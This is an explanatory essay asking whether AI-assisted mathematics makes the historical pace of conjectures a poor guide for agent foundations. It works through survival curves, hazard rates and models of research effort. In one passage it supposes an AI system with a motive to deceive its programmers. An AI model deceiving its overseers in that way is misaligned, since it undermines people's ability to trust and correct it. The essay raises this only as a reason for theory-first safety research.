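# Does AI-assisted mathematics make the historical pace of foundational problems a bad guide for agent foundations?

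## What is agent foundations, and why was its pace guessed from the history of mathematics?

Agent foundations is a field of research that seeks exact mathematical accounts of agency. Researchers in the field want to know how something with beliefs and goals should reason about itself, about logic and about a world that contains it. They study the idealized agent, an abstract decision-maker with no particular hardware or programming language behind it, in roughly the way that geometers study the triangle and ignore the wood or paper of any actual one. (An AI agent is something else: a running copy of an AI model that takes many steps and uses tools, often alongside other copies.)

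Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a list of open problems and six supporting papers. In July 2016 MIRI changed the overview's title to one beginning with "Agent Foundations", to distinguish it from another agenda it was about to pursue in parallel. The field is now called agent foundations. MIRI's researchers expected AI systems to outthink people eventually, and they wanted a theory that would help with alignment, the task of building such systems so that they reliably pursue the goals people intend.

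### The problems

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He watches the screen, presses buttons and can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff as everything around her. Alexei's situation has a good theory, AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is a formula for an idealized agent that weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it weighs could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant wanted an equally clear theory for Emmy but did not have one.

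An idealized agent that is part of the world it models can only use models smaller than that world. This conflicts with the standard account of learning, in which a reasoner starts with many complete hypotheses and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Such an agent cannot store even one complete hypothesis, so the true one is never among those it considers.

An idealized agent with limited time to think must also assign sensible probabilities to logical claims it has not proved. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate this with a box containing a contraption of ramps and levers. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone could know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability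 theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs.

An idealized agent that builds a successor, or copies or rewrites itself, needs grounds for trusting a reasoner at least as capable as itself. It cannot check in advance everything the successor would do, because then the successor would be no smarter. In formal logic, it also cannot rely on the natural argument that its own reasoning is sound, so a successor that reasons the same way must be sound too. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on such a system cannot prove that a successor relying on the same system is sound.

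Finally, an idealized agent that knows its own program has to choose even though its choice is already a logical fact. Suppose it can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it has worked out that it will take the ten, then the probability of its taking the five is zero, and the usual formula for what would follow from taking the five,

P(outcome | five) = P(outcome and five) / P(five),

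comes to 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant go on to a stranger failure. Their idealized agent searches for a proof of some statement of the form "taking the five yields x, and taking the ten yields y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the statement "if it takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

- Suppose that S has a proof. The idealized agent finds it and takes the five.
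- S is then true. The first half is true because taking the five does yield 5, and the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
- So a proof of S would make S true, and the idealized agent can prove as much about itself.
- By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, any system of this kind that can prove "a proof of S would make S true" can also prove S.

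The proof therefore exists, and with enough search time the idealized agent takes the five. More thinking does not help, because the agent lacks a correct account of what would happen if it took an action that, as a matter of logic, it does not take, and no such account was available.

### Why MIRI thought theory had to come first

Soares and Fallenstein doubted that testing alone could show that a system more capable than its designers was safe. They cited a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. They wanted to know exactly what problem an AI system is supposed to solve, and exactly why a given design should be expected to solve it. The second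 question could not be answered for particular designs until they existed, but the problem could be described precisely before then.

They also chose topics that they thought people could not safely hand over to AI. For example, an AI system with a motive to deceive its programmers would be a poor choice to research how to remove that motive. They allowed that early smarter-than-human systems might do some of the work if people had enough reason to trust the results. They expected progress in the near future but found it "less clear" whether anyone could solve the problems fully.

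Others disputed the need for a finished theory of agency. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records a meeting at which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said he knew of no technique for making a powerful AI system safe after it had been built without regard to safety. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought that the more technical safety research people do, the later in the design process they can add safety. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, doubted that a component would be dangerous merely because nobody understood its inner workings. If Steinhardt and Amodei were right, the theory was less important. But if Yudkowsky was right, the field had to finish it in time to help make advanced AI safe, so it mattered how long such theories take.

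### The argument from past problems

A reference class is a set of past cases people use to estimate how a new case will go. For example, a family planning a new kitchen can ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took before looking at their own builder's schedule. The method is only as good as the choice of cases, and for agent foundations the obvious candidate is mathematics.

In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion thread, one participant recalls that around 2012 to 2014 MIRI often presented alignment as more a mathematical problem than a programming one. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, Bergal estimated how long mathematical problems stay open. She fitted a curve to the fates of conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that about half were still open after 117 years. She added that these times may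 help form a prior (a starting estimate) for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those problems are similar to mathematical ones.

The argument that the following sections test can be put in four steps:

1. The open problems of agent foundations resemble foundational problems in mathematics and logic.
2. Foundational problems in mathematics and logic took decades or longer.
3. Whatever set that pace will go on setting it.
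4. So agent foundations will probably not be finished within a decade or two.

If half of all problems are solved within 117 years and the chance per year stays constant, any one problem has roughly an 11 per cent chance of being solved in the next twenty years. A field that needs answers to several such problems would have a lower chance of getting them all in that time, unless solving one also solved the others.

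The full argument is a reconstruction. Bergal supplies the evidence for premise 2, and her phrase "to the extent that" makes premise 1 a condition. She does not mention agent foundations or draw any conclusion about when it might be finished. She also does not state premise 3, although anyone who projects a past rate forward relies on it. Other writers come close to the argument without making it. In the essay *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky says he would not call any of the difficulties of alignment impossible for people with a hundred years to work on them, but he does not derive the hundred years from the history of mathematics. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, compares alignment with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He uses the comparison to indicate how hard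 alignment in general is, and does not estimate how many years it will take.

Premise 1 has drawn the most open disagreement. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) writes that his methods are almost exclusively mathematical. He reads mathematics books, tries to formulate and prove theorems, and has never felt the need for an experiment. But he wants to understand something in the real world, and he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects describe it. He prefers to compare this work to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which gave a loose everyday idea an exact definition that engineers could later build on. One critic replied that this comparison assumes what it should prove, because computation may be unusual in having such a clean definition, and many other intuitive ideas have resisted every attempt to give them one. Another reader answered with a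 list of concepts that began in philosophical or mathematical thought, from Galileo's relativity to information theory, and objected to using base rates to dismiss an entire approach. The critic's point is harder to answer here, because a list of successes does not show how often such attempts succeed or how long they take.

### Formulation and resolution

The word "solve" covers two kinds of work. Formulation is turning an informal question into a statement precise enough to prove or disprove. Resolution is proving or disproving such a statement.

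Chess, an example Soares and Fallenstein use for a related purpose, shows the difference between formulating a problem and resolving it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described chess as a tree of positions that a machine could, in principle, search from the end of the game backwards. Shannon's description makes it easy to formulate an exact claim, such as "the player with the white pieces can force at least a draw". Nobody has resolved that claim by proving or disproving it, because the complete tree is far too big to search. Soares and Fallenstein describe their own task as doing for general intelligence what Shannon did for computer chess, so a large part of it is formulation.

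The distinction matters because Bergal measures from the date a conjecture was proposed, so her figures leave out the time people had already spent finding the right statement, which can be long. In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, recalls that philosophers wondered for centuries how people learn what causes what, until Judea Pearl and others gave the question a mathematical form in the 1990s. Software that applied the mathematics soon followed. Muehlhauser's impression was that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering and much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out.

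Many questions in agent foundations are still at the earlier stage. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* complains that decision theory and the study of embedded agents are full of ill-defined problems. His example is the problem that the idealized agent with the two banknotes fails to solve. He argues that before anyone can prove a theorem about what would follow from a logically impossible choice, somebody has to list the properties a good answer must have, which takes philosophical progress. A working mathematician in the same thread agrees.

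### Where AI enters the argument

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Recent ones can write computer code and mathematical proofs as well as prose. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so readers don't have to take the steps on trust. Lean is the proof assistant mathematicians and AI companies use most for this work.

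AI-assisted mathematics bears on premise 3. Until recently people found nearly all proofs, so the pace depended on how many mathematicians there were, how long they lived and what they chose to work on. If AI systems now find proofs that people could not, or find them much sooner than people would, then the pace no longer depends only on those factors, and past centuries are a worse guide to the future of mathematics.

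How far that result carries over to agent foundations depends on premise 1. Producing proofs faster helps most where the statements are already precise and someone needs them proved. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, an essay by a researcher who works on the mathematics of AIXI, reports that Yudkowsky asked at a recent conference whether anyone's plan for alignment was actually waiting for a mathematical problem to be solved. In the essay's view, no one there really had an account of how even a perfect source of proofs would lead to a safe superintelligence. On this reading, MIRI's researchers proved theorems to become less confused about agency, never to build them into a machine, and much of the benefit came from doing the proving themselves.

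## How long did hard mathematical problems take before AI could help?

Two studies have measured how long mathematical conjectures stay open. AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, with the dates when people proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. Bergal's 117-year half-life (the time after which half of a set of problems have answers) is based on this study. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures. They searched for the year each one was first stated and, if it had been resolved, the year someone proved or disproved it. They could not establish the dates for 16. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had resolved 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open.

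Both data sets come from Wikipedia, so they share any faults in its record of mathematics and probably many of the same conjectures. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys would be.

Hisano and Sornette were responding to a December 2010 *New Scientist* article in which Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the histories of 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50 per cent chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. One reader objected that they had looked only at solved problems. Leaving out open problems removes many of the slowest cases, but including them is awkward because nobody knows how long they will take.

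### How a survival curve counts open problems

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. When a cancer study ends, some patients are still alive, and researchers know only that they survived at least until then. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the standard remedy, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Bergal applied to conjectures. It produces a survival curve, which in this case shows the share of conjectures still open a given number of years after they were posed.

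In an imaginary set of five conjectures, mathematicians solved three, after 10, 40 and 90 years. The other two are still open after 20 and 60 years.

| Years since posing | What happens | Conjectures under observation just before | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One is solved | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 | One reaches its present age, still open | 4 | 80% |
| 40 | One is solved | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
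| 60 | One reaches its present age, still open | 2 | 53% |
| 90 | One is solved | 1 | 53% × 0 = 0% |

At each solution, we multiply the previous share by the fraction of observed conjectures that remain open. An open conjecture counts for every year it has been open so far, then leaves the calculation without lowering the curve. Averaging only the three solved conjectures would give 47 years, but would ignore how long the other two have remained open.

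Under this method, the curve falls to zero in the last row because the oldest conjecture in the set happens to have been solved, but one case is poor evidence that no conjecture lasts longer than 90 years. Bergal's curve ends the same way, at 750 years. She left that point out of her exponential fit because the spreadsheet function could not accept a zero, though she thought the point looked roughly consistent with the fit.

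Clark and colleagues warn that the method works only if the cases that drop out have the same prospects as those that stay. For conjectures, this means that a problem posed in 1990 and still open today must be as likely to be solved at age 60 as a problem posed in 1850 was. This assumption fails if mathematicians now solve problems faster or slower than they used to.

### From a half-life to a chance per year

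The hazard rate is the chance per year that someone resolves a problem that is still open. An exponential survival curve has a constant hazard rate, so a half-life is enough to calculate it:

hazard rate = ln 2 / 117 = 0.693 / 117 ≈ 0.0059, or 0.59 per cent a year.

Over ten years the chance is 1 − 2^(−10/117), or about 5.8 per cent. The average wait is about 169 years, which is longer than the half-life because a few very slow problems raise the average.

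Hisano and Sornette estimated a higher rate using simulations. They generated lists of conjectures in which the rate of new conjectures grew by 2 per cent a year, gave each conjecture a random resolution time, and adjusted the distribution of those times until the simulated lists resembled the real one. They excluded resolution times under 20 years from this comparison because they thought the real list was least complete there. The best-fitting exponential distribution had a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years, a half-life of 69 years and about a 9.5 per cent chance of resolution within ten years.

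They had little confidence in the result. They tried three other families of curve, found no significant difference in fit, and kept the exponential because it was the simplest. The choice matters mainly for old problems. Their lognormal curve has a half-life of 67 years, almost the same as the exponential, but it leaves about 10 per cent of problems open after 300 years, where the exponential leaves 5 per cent. They wrote that the process was too changeable and the data too few "to allow for a meaningful conclusion", and that they could not really reject a constant rate of 1 per cent a year. The journal version has a more cautious title than the original, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013).

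They still offered a best guess of 41 per cent for a solution to P versus NP by 2024. They do not set out the calculation, but the figure matches a constant 1 per cent a year over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely (1 − e^(−0.53) ≈ 41 per cent). By 2012, though, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, and at the same rate a problem still open in January 2012 had only about an 11 per cent chance of being solved by 2024. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved on 28 November 2026. A single unsolved problem would be only weak evidence against a forecast of 50 per cent, and it is almost no evidence against a forecast of 11 per cent.

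A constant hazard rate also implies that a conjecture that has been open for three centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, a post written with Ken Regan, compares this with a rule of thumb about lifespans. Under that rule, something encountered at a random moment in its life, when it is *t* years old, has a 75 per cent chance of lasting at least another *t*/3 years. A conjecture aged 87 therefore has a 75 per cent chance of staying open for at least 29 more years. A hazard rate of 1 per cent a year gives almost the same chance, since 0.99^29 is just under 0.75. The two estimates diverge for older conjectures. For one aged 300, the rule gives a 75 per cent chance of staying open for another century, while the constant rate gives 37 per cent.

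There is good reason to expect old problems to be solved more slowly, because a long failure is evidence of difficulty. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a study by Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives a formula for this. In its simplest version, if the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then the estimated chance for the next year after *n* years of failure is 1/(N + *n*). Bergal's data suggest an N of about 170, so a problem that has gone unsolved for 170 years would have an estimated chance of 1 in 340. The estimate changes little for young problems, and for those that MIRI listed in 2014 it would have gone from 1 in 170 to 1 in 182 by 2026.

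Coefficient Giving considered four reference classes to estimate when AI might match people across a wide range of work. It judged that mathematical conjectures had the best data of the four but were the least informative, because proving a conjecture seemed so unlike building such an AI. Agent foundations is closer to mathematics than building such an AI is.

### Which way the biases push

Wikipedia's editors record the conjectures that people remember, and Bergal thinks people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was eventually solved. The data would then omit forgotten unsolved conjectures, making mathematics look too successful and the half-life too short. She suspects that very recent solutions are also easier to remember, which probably biases the data in the same direction by adding successes.

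Some problems are famous because they stayed unsolved, which biases the sample the other way. When someone proves a conjecture within a year or two, it becomes an ordinary theorem and few people recall that it was ever in doubt. Fermat's Last Theorem is famous largely because it went unproved for some 350 years. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve. If they were right, the half-life is too long for mathematical problems in general, though not necessarily for agent foundations. Famous problems are the right comparison if the field's problems are as hard, but if many of them are ordinary questions that few people have tried, the sample makes them look slower to solve than they are.

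Growth in the number of mathematicians probably makes the half-life too long as a forecast. The data include centuries in which very few people could work on any problem, and *New Scientist* printed a criticism along these lines in 2011, adding that methods of proof had improved too. But the number of conjectures has also grown, tripling about every 55 years in Hisano and Sornette's data. That is close to the growth of the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If the stand-in were exact, each conjecture would have about as many mathematicians as before and the bias would be small. They thought it probably understated the true number. (Some models make the hazard rate depend on effort instead of calendar years.)

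The same growth makes the average time for solved problems much too low as an estimate for all problems. On a fast-growing list, most conjectures are young, and the slow ones among them have not had time to be solved. If the number of new conjectures grows by 2 per cent a year and the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year, the solved conjectures will have taken an average of 1/(0.02 + 0.01), or about 33 years, while the true average is 100 years. The Kaplan-Meier estimate avoids this particular error.

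The shortage of very old conjectures makes the far end of the curve unreliable, as Bergal acknowledges, but it doesn't bias the curve up or down. Clark and colleagues suggest that it may be better to cut such a curve short, because the uncertainty near the end is often too wide for the line to mean much.

Nobody has measured these biases well enough to know their net effect. The 0.59 per cent baseline is a reasonable starting point for a famous conjecture that many good mathematicians have attempted, and a hazard rate of 1 per cent would be about as defensible.

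### The time before there is a conjecture

A foundational question takes time to formulate and time to resolve, and both studies record only the time to resolve it. Cases with known dates give some idea of how long formulation can take.

The formulation of probability took centuries. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes when players abandon a game of chance early. In 1933, 279 years later, Andrei Kolmogorov published the axioms that most mathematicians now use. All of that time counts as formulation because mathematicians were working out what probability is and had no single conjecture to prove.

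Still, the wait was less serious than 279 years suggests. Mathematicians did a great deal without agreed axioms. Jacob Bernoulli's law of large numbers, for example, appeared in 1713. Kolmogorov's axioms also depend on measure theory, a general account of size that Henri Lebesgue and others developed only around 1900, so the final stage took a few decades. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) describes his book as an exposition, not a research contribution, and Kolmogorov wrote in the book's preface that specialists had been constructing probability in this way for some time. His contribution was to make the axioms about probability itself. Eugen Slutsky in 1922 and Kolmogorov in 1927 had proposed more general theories, but both had relied on the classical account to say where probability fitted in. The work was not entirely finished in 1933 either, since readers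 who studied the axioms and definitions closely soon found several inadequacies.

The decision problem moved much faster. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would determine whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such method exists. Most of the difficulty in those eight years was formulation. A working method would have settled the matter without any general definition, but to prove that there is no method, one has to define what a method is. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* quotes Turing stating the problem in both forms. He asks first for a "general process" and then for a machine of the kind he had just defined. With the definition in hand, his argument was short:

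- No machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a particular symbol.
- For each machine, Turing could write a logical formula that is provable exactly when that machine prints the symbol.
- A machine that could decide which formulas are provable could therefore answer the question about printing, which is impossible.

Other researchers proposed quite different definitions of a method, and Mundici and Sieg (1998), in *Computability theory*, note that these always picked out the same class of functions. That agreement is strong evidence that the formulation captured the informal idea. Turing's paper is the precedent that Altair prefers for agent foundations, and it is by far the quickest of the cases here, but a late starting date makes it look quicker than it was. Leibniz was already hoping for a way to settle arguments by calculation in the seventeenth century, about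 250 years earlier.

The continuum hypothesis seems at first to be a clear case of slow resolution, taking 85 years from conjecture to final proof. In 1874 Georg Cantor showed that the real numbers cannot be paired off one to one with the whole numbers, so there is more than one size of infinity. Koellner (2011), in *The Continuum Hypothesis*, says that Cantor was certainly using such pairings to test for equal size by 1878. That year Cantor conjectured that no set of real numbers has a size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Hilbert put the question first on his list of open problems and failed to answer it himself. Nautilus' *How a Hypothesis Can Be Neither True Nor False* recounts that Kurt Gödel proved in 1940 that the hypothesis cannot be disproved, and that Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that it cannot be proved. Callard and Yourgrau (2026), in *Who Proved the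 Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis?*, observe that Cohen routinely gets credit for the whole result although Gödel proved half of it.

The continuum hypothesis took 85 years to go from conjecture to final proof, but Gödel and Cohen settled a slightly different question from Cantor's. They settled whether the hypothesis can be proved or disproved from a particular set of axioms, now known as ZFC. Ernst Zermelo published the first version of these axioms in 1908, and they reached roughly their modern form around 1922, so about half of the 85 years had passed before anyone could state that question. In 2011, Koellner still called the hypothesis one of the most central open problems in set theory. Someone compiling a list of conjectures could reasonably record it as resolved after 85 years or as open after more than 130.

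Three cases, all of them successes, are not enough to estimate a half-life for formulation, and nobody keeps a list of informal questions and when each was first asked. But the cases show how much the 0.59 per cent baseline can mislead when a question in agent foundations still lacks a precise statement. The baseline leaves out the time needed to find one, which could be anything from a few years to a few centuries. Sometimes the answer follows almost immediately after the definition, as it did with Turing.

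### When computers ended the wait

Computers helped to finish some old problems long before language models could write proofs. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with the help of a computer in 1976, 124 years after Guthrie's question.

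Building on Kempe's ideas, they supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a set of well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that any such smallest map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer then checked that a four-colouring of a smaller map could be extended to the full map. So no smallest map needing five colours could exist, which means that no map needs five colours. People devised the argument and used the computer to do far more checking than anyone could do by hand.

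The Robbins problem gave the computer a larger part. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say only that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third is

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x.

Alfred Tarski and others tried the problem without success. In the following decades Steve Winker proved that the answer would be yes if certain extra conditions held. In October 1996 EQP, a program William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, derived one of those conditions from the three equations after searching for about eight days. The problem had been open for 63 years. The program found the missing steps itself, although McCune had designed the search and used Winker's work to choose its target.

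In 1998 Thomas Hales used extensive computation to prove Kepler's 1611 conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. *The top 10 mathematical achievements of the last 5ish years, maybe* (Elwes, 2015) includes a 2012 proof, by exhaustive computer search, that a Sudoku puzzle with a unique solution needs at least 17 clues. Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant to check the four-colour theorem in 2005, and Hales's team finished checking the Kepler proof in the same way in 2014. These two checks made existing results more certain but did not shorten the time it took to prove them.

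No one has been able to measure a general acceleration from any of this. The computers of the time helped when people had already reduced a problem to a finite list of cases or a search among equations, and few famous conjectures could be reduced that far. AI Impacts' data run to 2020, 44 years after Appel and Haken's proof, and a single constant hazard rate still fits them closely. This fit is only modest evidence that the pace didn't change, because the data are grouped by the age of the conjecture, which mixes solutions from different centuries. Hisano and Sornette hoped to detect a change in mathematicians' productivity but concluded that they first needed a better model of how fast new conjectures appear. Their 84 open conjectures, at 0.59 per cent a year each, would yield about five solutions in a decade. If computers had raised that to six or seven, the increase would have been too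 small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

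## What would count as breaking a historical timescale?

A real acceleration would be noticeable after only a few proofs. Hisano and Sornette's list has 84 open conjectures. At the old pace of about five solutions a decade, the chance of mathematicians solving four or more of them in a single year is about 0.2 per cent. Even if each conjecture had a 1 per cent chance of being solved each year, the chance of four or more solutions in a year would be only about 1 per cent. Two such years in a row would be very hard to put down to luck.

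This calculation works only if someone draws up the list before the solutions arrive. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom complain in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that people announce AI's successes and not its failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". The calculation also treats the conjectures as independent, though one new technique can solve several. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that techniques related to one AI solution led to solutions of other important problems within a few days, and a cluster like that is closer to one surprising event than to several.

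### Calendar time and effort

The hazard rate per calendar year is the product of two quantities:

hazard rate per year = chance per unit of effort × units of effort per year.

Suppose mathematicians put 20 researcher-years into a conjecture every year (a researcher-year is one person working for one year). A hazard rate of 0.59 per cent a year then means a chance of about 0.03 per cent per researcher-year. If AI systems add the equivalent of 1,980 more researcher-years each year, the hazard rate could rise a hundredfold while the chance per researcher-year stays at 0.03 per cent. The old timescale would no longer predict how many years the problem will take, even though solving it would take as much work as before.

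This matters when applying the result to another field. Cheap effort speeds up only the problems people apply it to. But if each unit of effort achieved more, a small field could progress faster on its existing budget.

The historical data cannot separate the two quantities. Hisano and Sornette wanted resolution times for a body of mathematicians of constant size, technology and ability, but they had only calendar dates and world population growth. To predict the effect of a large increase in effort, we therefore need a model of how effort turns into solutions, and three simple models give very different answers.

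### Constant yield

The constant-yield model gives every unit of effort the same chance of success. If effort per year rises by a factor of *m*, the chance of solving a problem within *t* years is

P = 1 − 2^(−*mt*/117),

where 117 is the half-life in years at the old level of effort. With a hundred times the effort, the exponent for ten years goes from −10/117 to −1,000/117, and the chance rises from 5.8 per cent to about 99.7 per cent. The half-life falls to 14 months.

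Under this model, the thousandth attempt is as likely to work as the first, and effort is interchangeable, so a hundred copies of an AI model working for a year achieve as much as a mathematician working for a century. Both assumptions are optimistic about how much extra effort helps. Copies of one AI model tend to try similar approaches, and if the first fifty fail for the same reason, the next fifty probably will too. Some problems also have to wait for a theory that people are developing for another purpose, as Kolmogorov's axioms had to wait for measure theory.

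### Difficulty spread over orders of magnitude

In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considered problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. His examples include fusion power, writing down a concrete description of human values, and the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

He gives each problem a threshold, D. Any amount of effort below D achieves nothing, and effort equal to D solves the problem completely. Since nobody knows D, he spreads its probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that D is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. If the plausible range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is

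P = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

When people have already spent some effort on a problem and failed, that amount becomes the new *x*. If *y* is ten orders of magnitude larger than *x*, a hundredfold rise in total effort covers two of the ten, so it solves about a fifth of such problems.

Total effort, meaning all the effort spent on a problem since someone posed it, grows much more slowly than effort per year. Suppose mathematicians have worked at a steady pace for 50 years on a large set of problems, and solving them all would take ten orders of magnitude more total effort. Another decade at that pace would solve 0.8 per cent of them. If the pace suddenly rises a hundredfold and stays there, the first decade solves about 13 per cent of the set, the second 3 per cent and the third less than 2 per cent. Total effort takes almost 50 years to rise a hundredfold. Progress therefore comes in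 a burst and then plateaus, unless effort keeps growing exponentially.

The figure of ten orders of magnitude is an assumption, and the historical half-life suggests that it is too high for typical conjectures. Coefficient Giving's study cites an estimate that US research effort grew by an average of 4.3 per cent a year from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, total effort rises a hundredfold in about 109 years, and on Bergal's curve mathematicians solve nearly half of all conjectures in that time. If effort grew by only 2 per cent a year, the same rise would take 233 years, long enough to solve three quarters of them. But the problems still open today are probably harder than the typical conjecture, so a hundredfold rise in effort may solve no more than a fifth of them.

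Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect support for returns that diminish in this way in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, whose title states their main finding. The spread-difficulty model predicts linear growth when effort grows exponentially, because each doubling of total effort achieves about as much as the last. However, growth in knowledge generally is only a rough proxy for progress on conjectures. Their supplementary list of conjectures proved since 1960 includes one that took 8 years and another that took 78. Calendar times like these cannot show whether difficulty spans ten orders of magnitude, since even 500 years is less than three orders of magnitude longer than one year.

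Cotton-Barratt describes two cases where the model fails. A task may include a long, predictable part that nobody can skip, so nobody can succeed until that part is complete. Or people may already know a slow but certain method, so the chance of success jumps once they have the resources to use it. A conjecture that mathematicians have reduced to a huge but finite check, as Appel and Haken did with the four-colour theorem, is an example of the second case. More computing power could settle several such conjectures at once without making any other problem easier.

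### Work in stages

The staged model divides the work into formulation and proof, with one following the other. If formulation takes a fraction *f* of the original time T, and proof becomes *s* times faster, the new total is

T × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

A problem might take 50 years to solve, with 40 spent finding the right statement and 10 proving it. If only the proof becomes 100 times faster, the 10 years shrink to about five weeks and the total falls to 40.1 years, a speed-up of about 1.25 times. Instant proofs would hardly improve on this, because the 40 years of formulation would remain. Computer engineers use the same calculation, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

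In the model, faster proofs do not speed up formulation. That is probably too strict, since mathematicians often test a definition by trying to prove things from it. If a quarter of the 40 years was spent on such tests, and AI made those 100 times faster too, the total would fall to about 30 years and the speed-up would be 1.66. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to cut formulation time from 40 years to less than five.

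### How the choice of "trial" changes a forecast

Tom Davidson's 2021 Coefficient Giving study shows how much depends on the unit used to count effort. He wanted to estimate when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how AI works, so his hypothetical forecaster knows only how much effort has gone in and that it has not succeeded yet.

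Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is the classic method for estimating the chance of success after a run of failures. After *n* failures, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at 1/(*n* + 2). With one trial a year from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, there were 64 failures by 2020, and the rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But applied at the start of 1956, the same rule would have given an absurd 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 per cent within ten years.

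Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's starting point with one based on past cases. He called the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some information about similar projects but none about the details of AI. The formula 1/(N + *n*) comes from this prior, and 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial. The full version divides *n* by a number *v*, so failures lower the estimate more slowly when *v* is larger, but he usually set *v* to 1. His central value of N for AGI was 300, compared with about 170 for mathematical conjectures.

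Davidson then tried three definitions of a trial: a calendar year, a 1 per cent rise in total researcher-years, and a 1 per cent rise in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4, 8 and 15 per cent respectively. The second is higher because AI research was growing by about 11 per cent a year, against 4.3 per cent for American research as a whole, so each calendar year contained about two and a half times the usual number of trials. The third is higher still because he expected computation to become much cheaper and developers to spend far more on it, and because he gave weight to the view that serious attempts had begun only recently.

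The gap is wider when effort jumps a hundredfold. Suppose a conjecture has been open for 50 years at a steady level of effort. Each definition below counts a year at that level as one trial. With N = 170 and *v* = 1, Davidson's formula gives the next trial a 1/220 chance of success, and the chance that at least one of the next *k* trials succeeds is *k*/(219 + *k*).

| What counts as a trial | Trials in ten years at 100 times the effort | Chance of a solution |
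|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 10 | 4% |
| A 2% rise in total effort | 154 | 41% |
| A fixed amount of effort | 1,000 | 82% |

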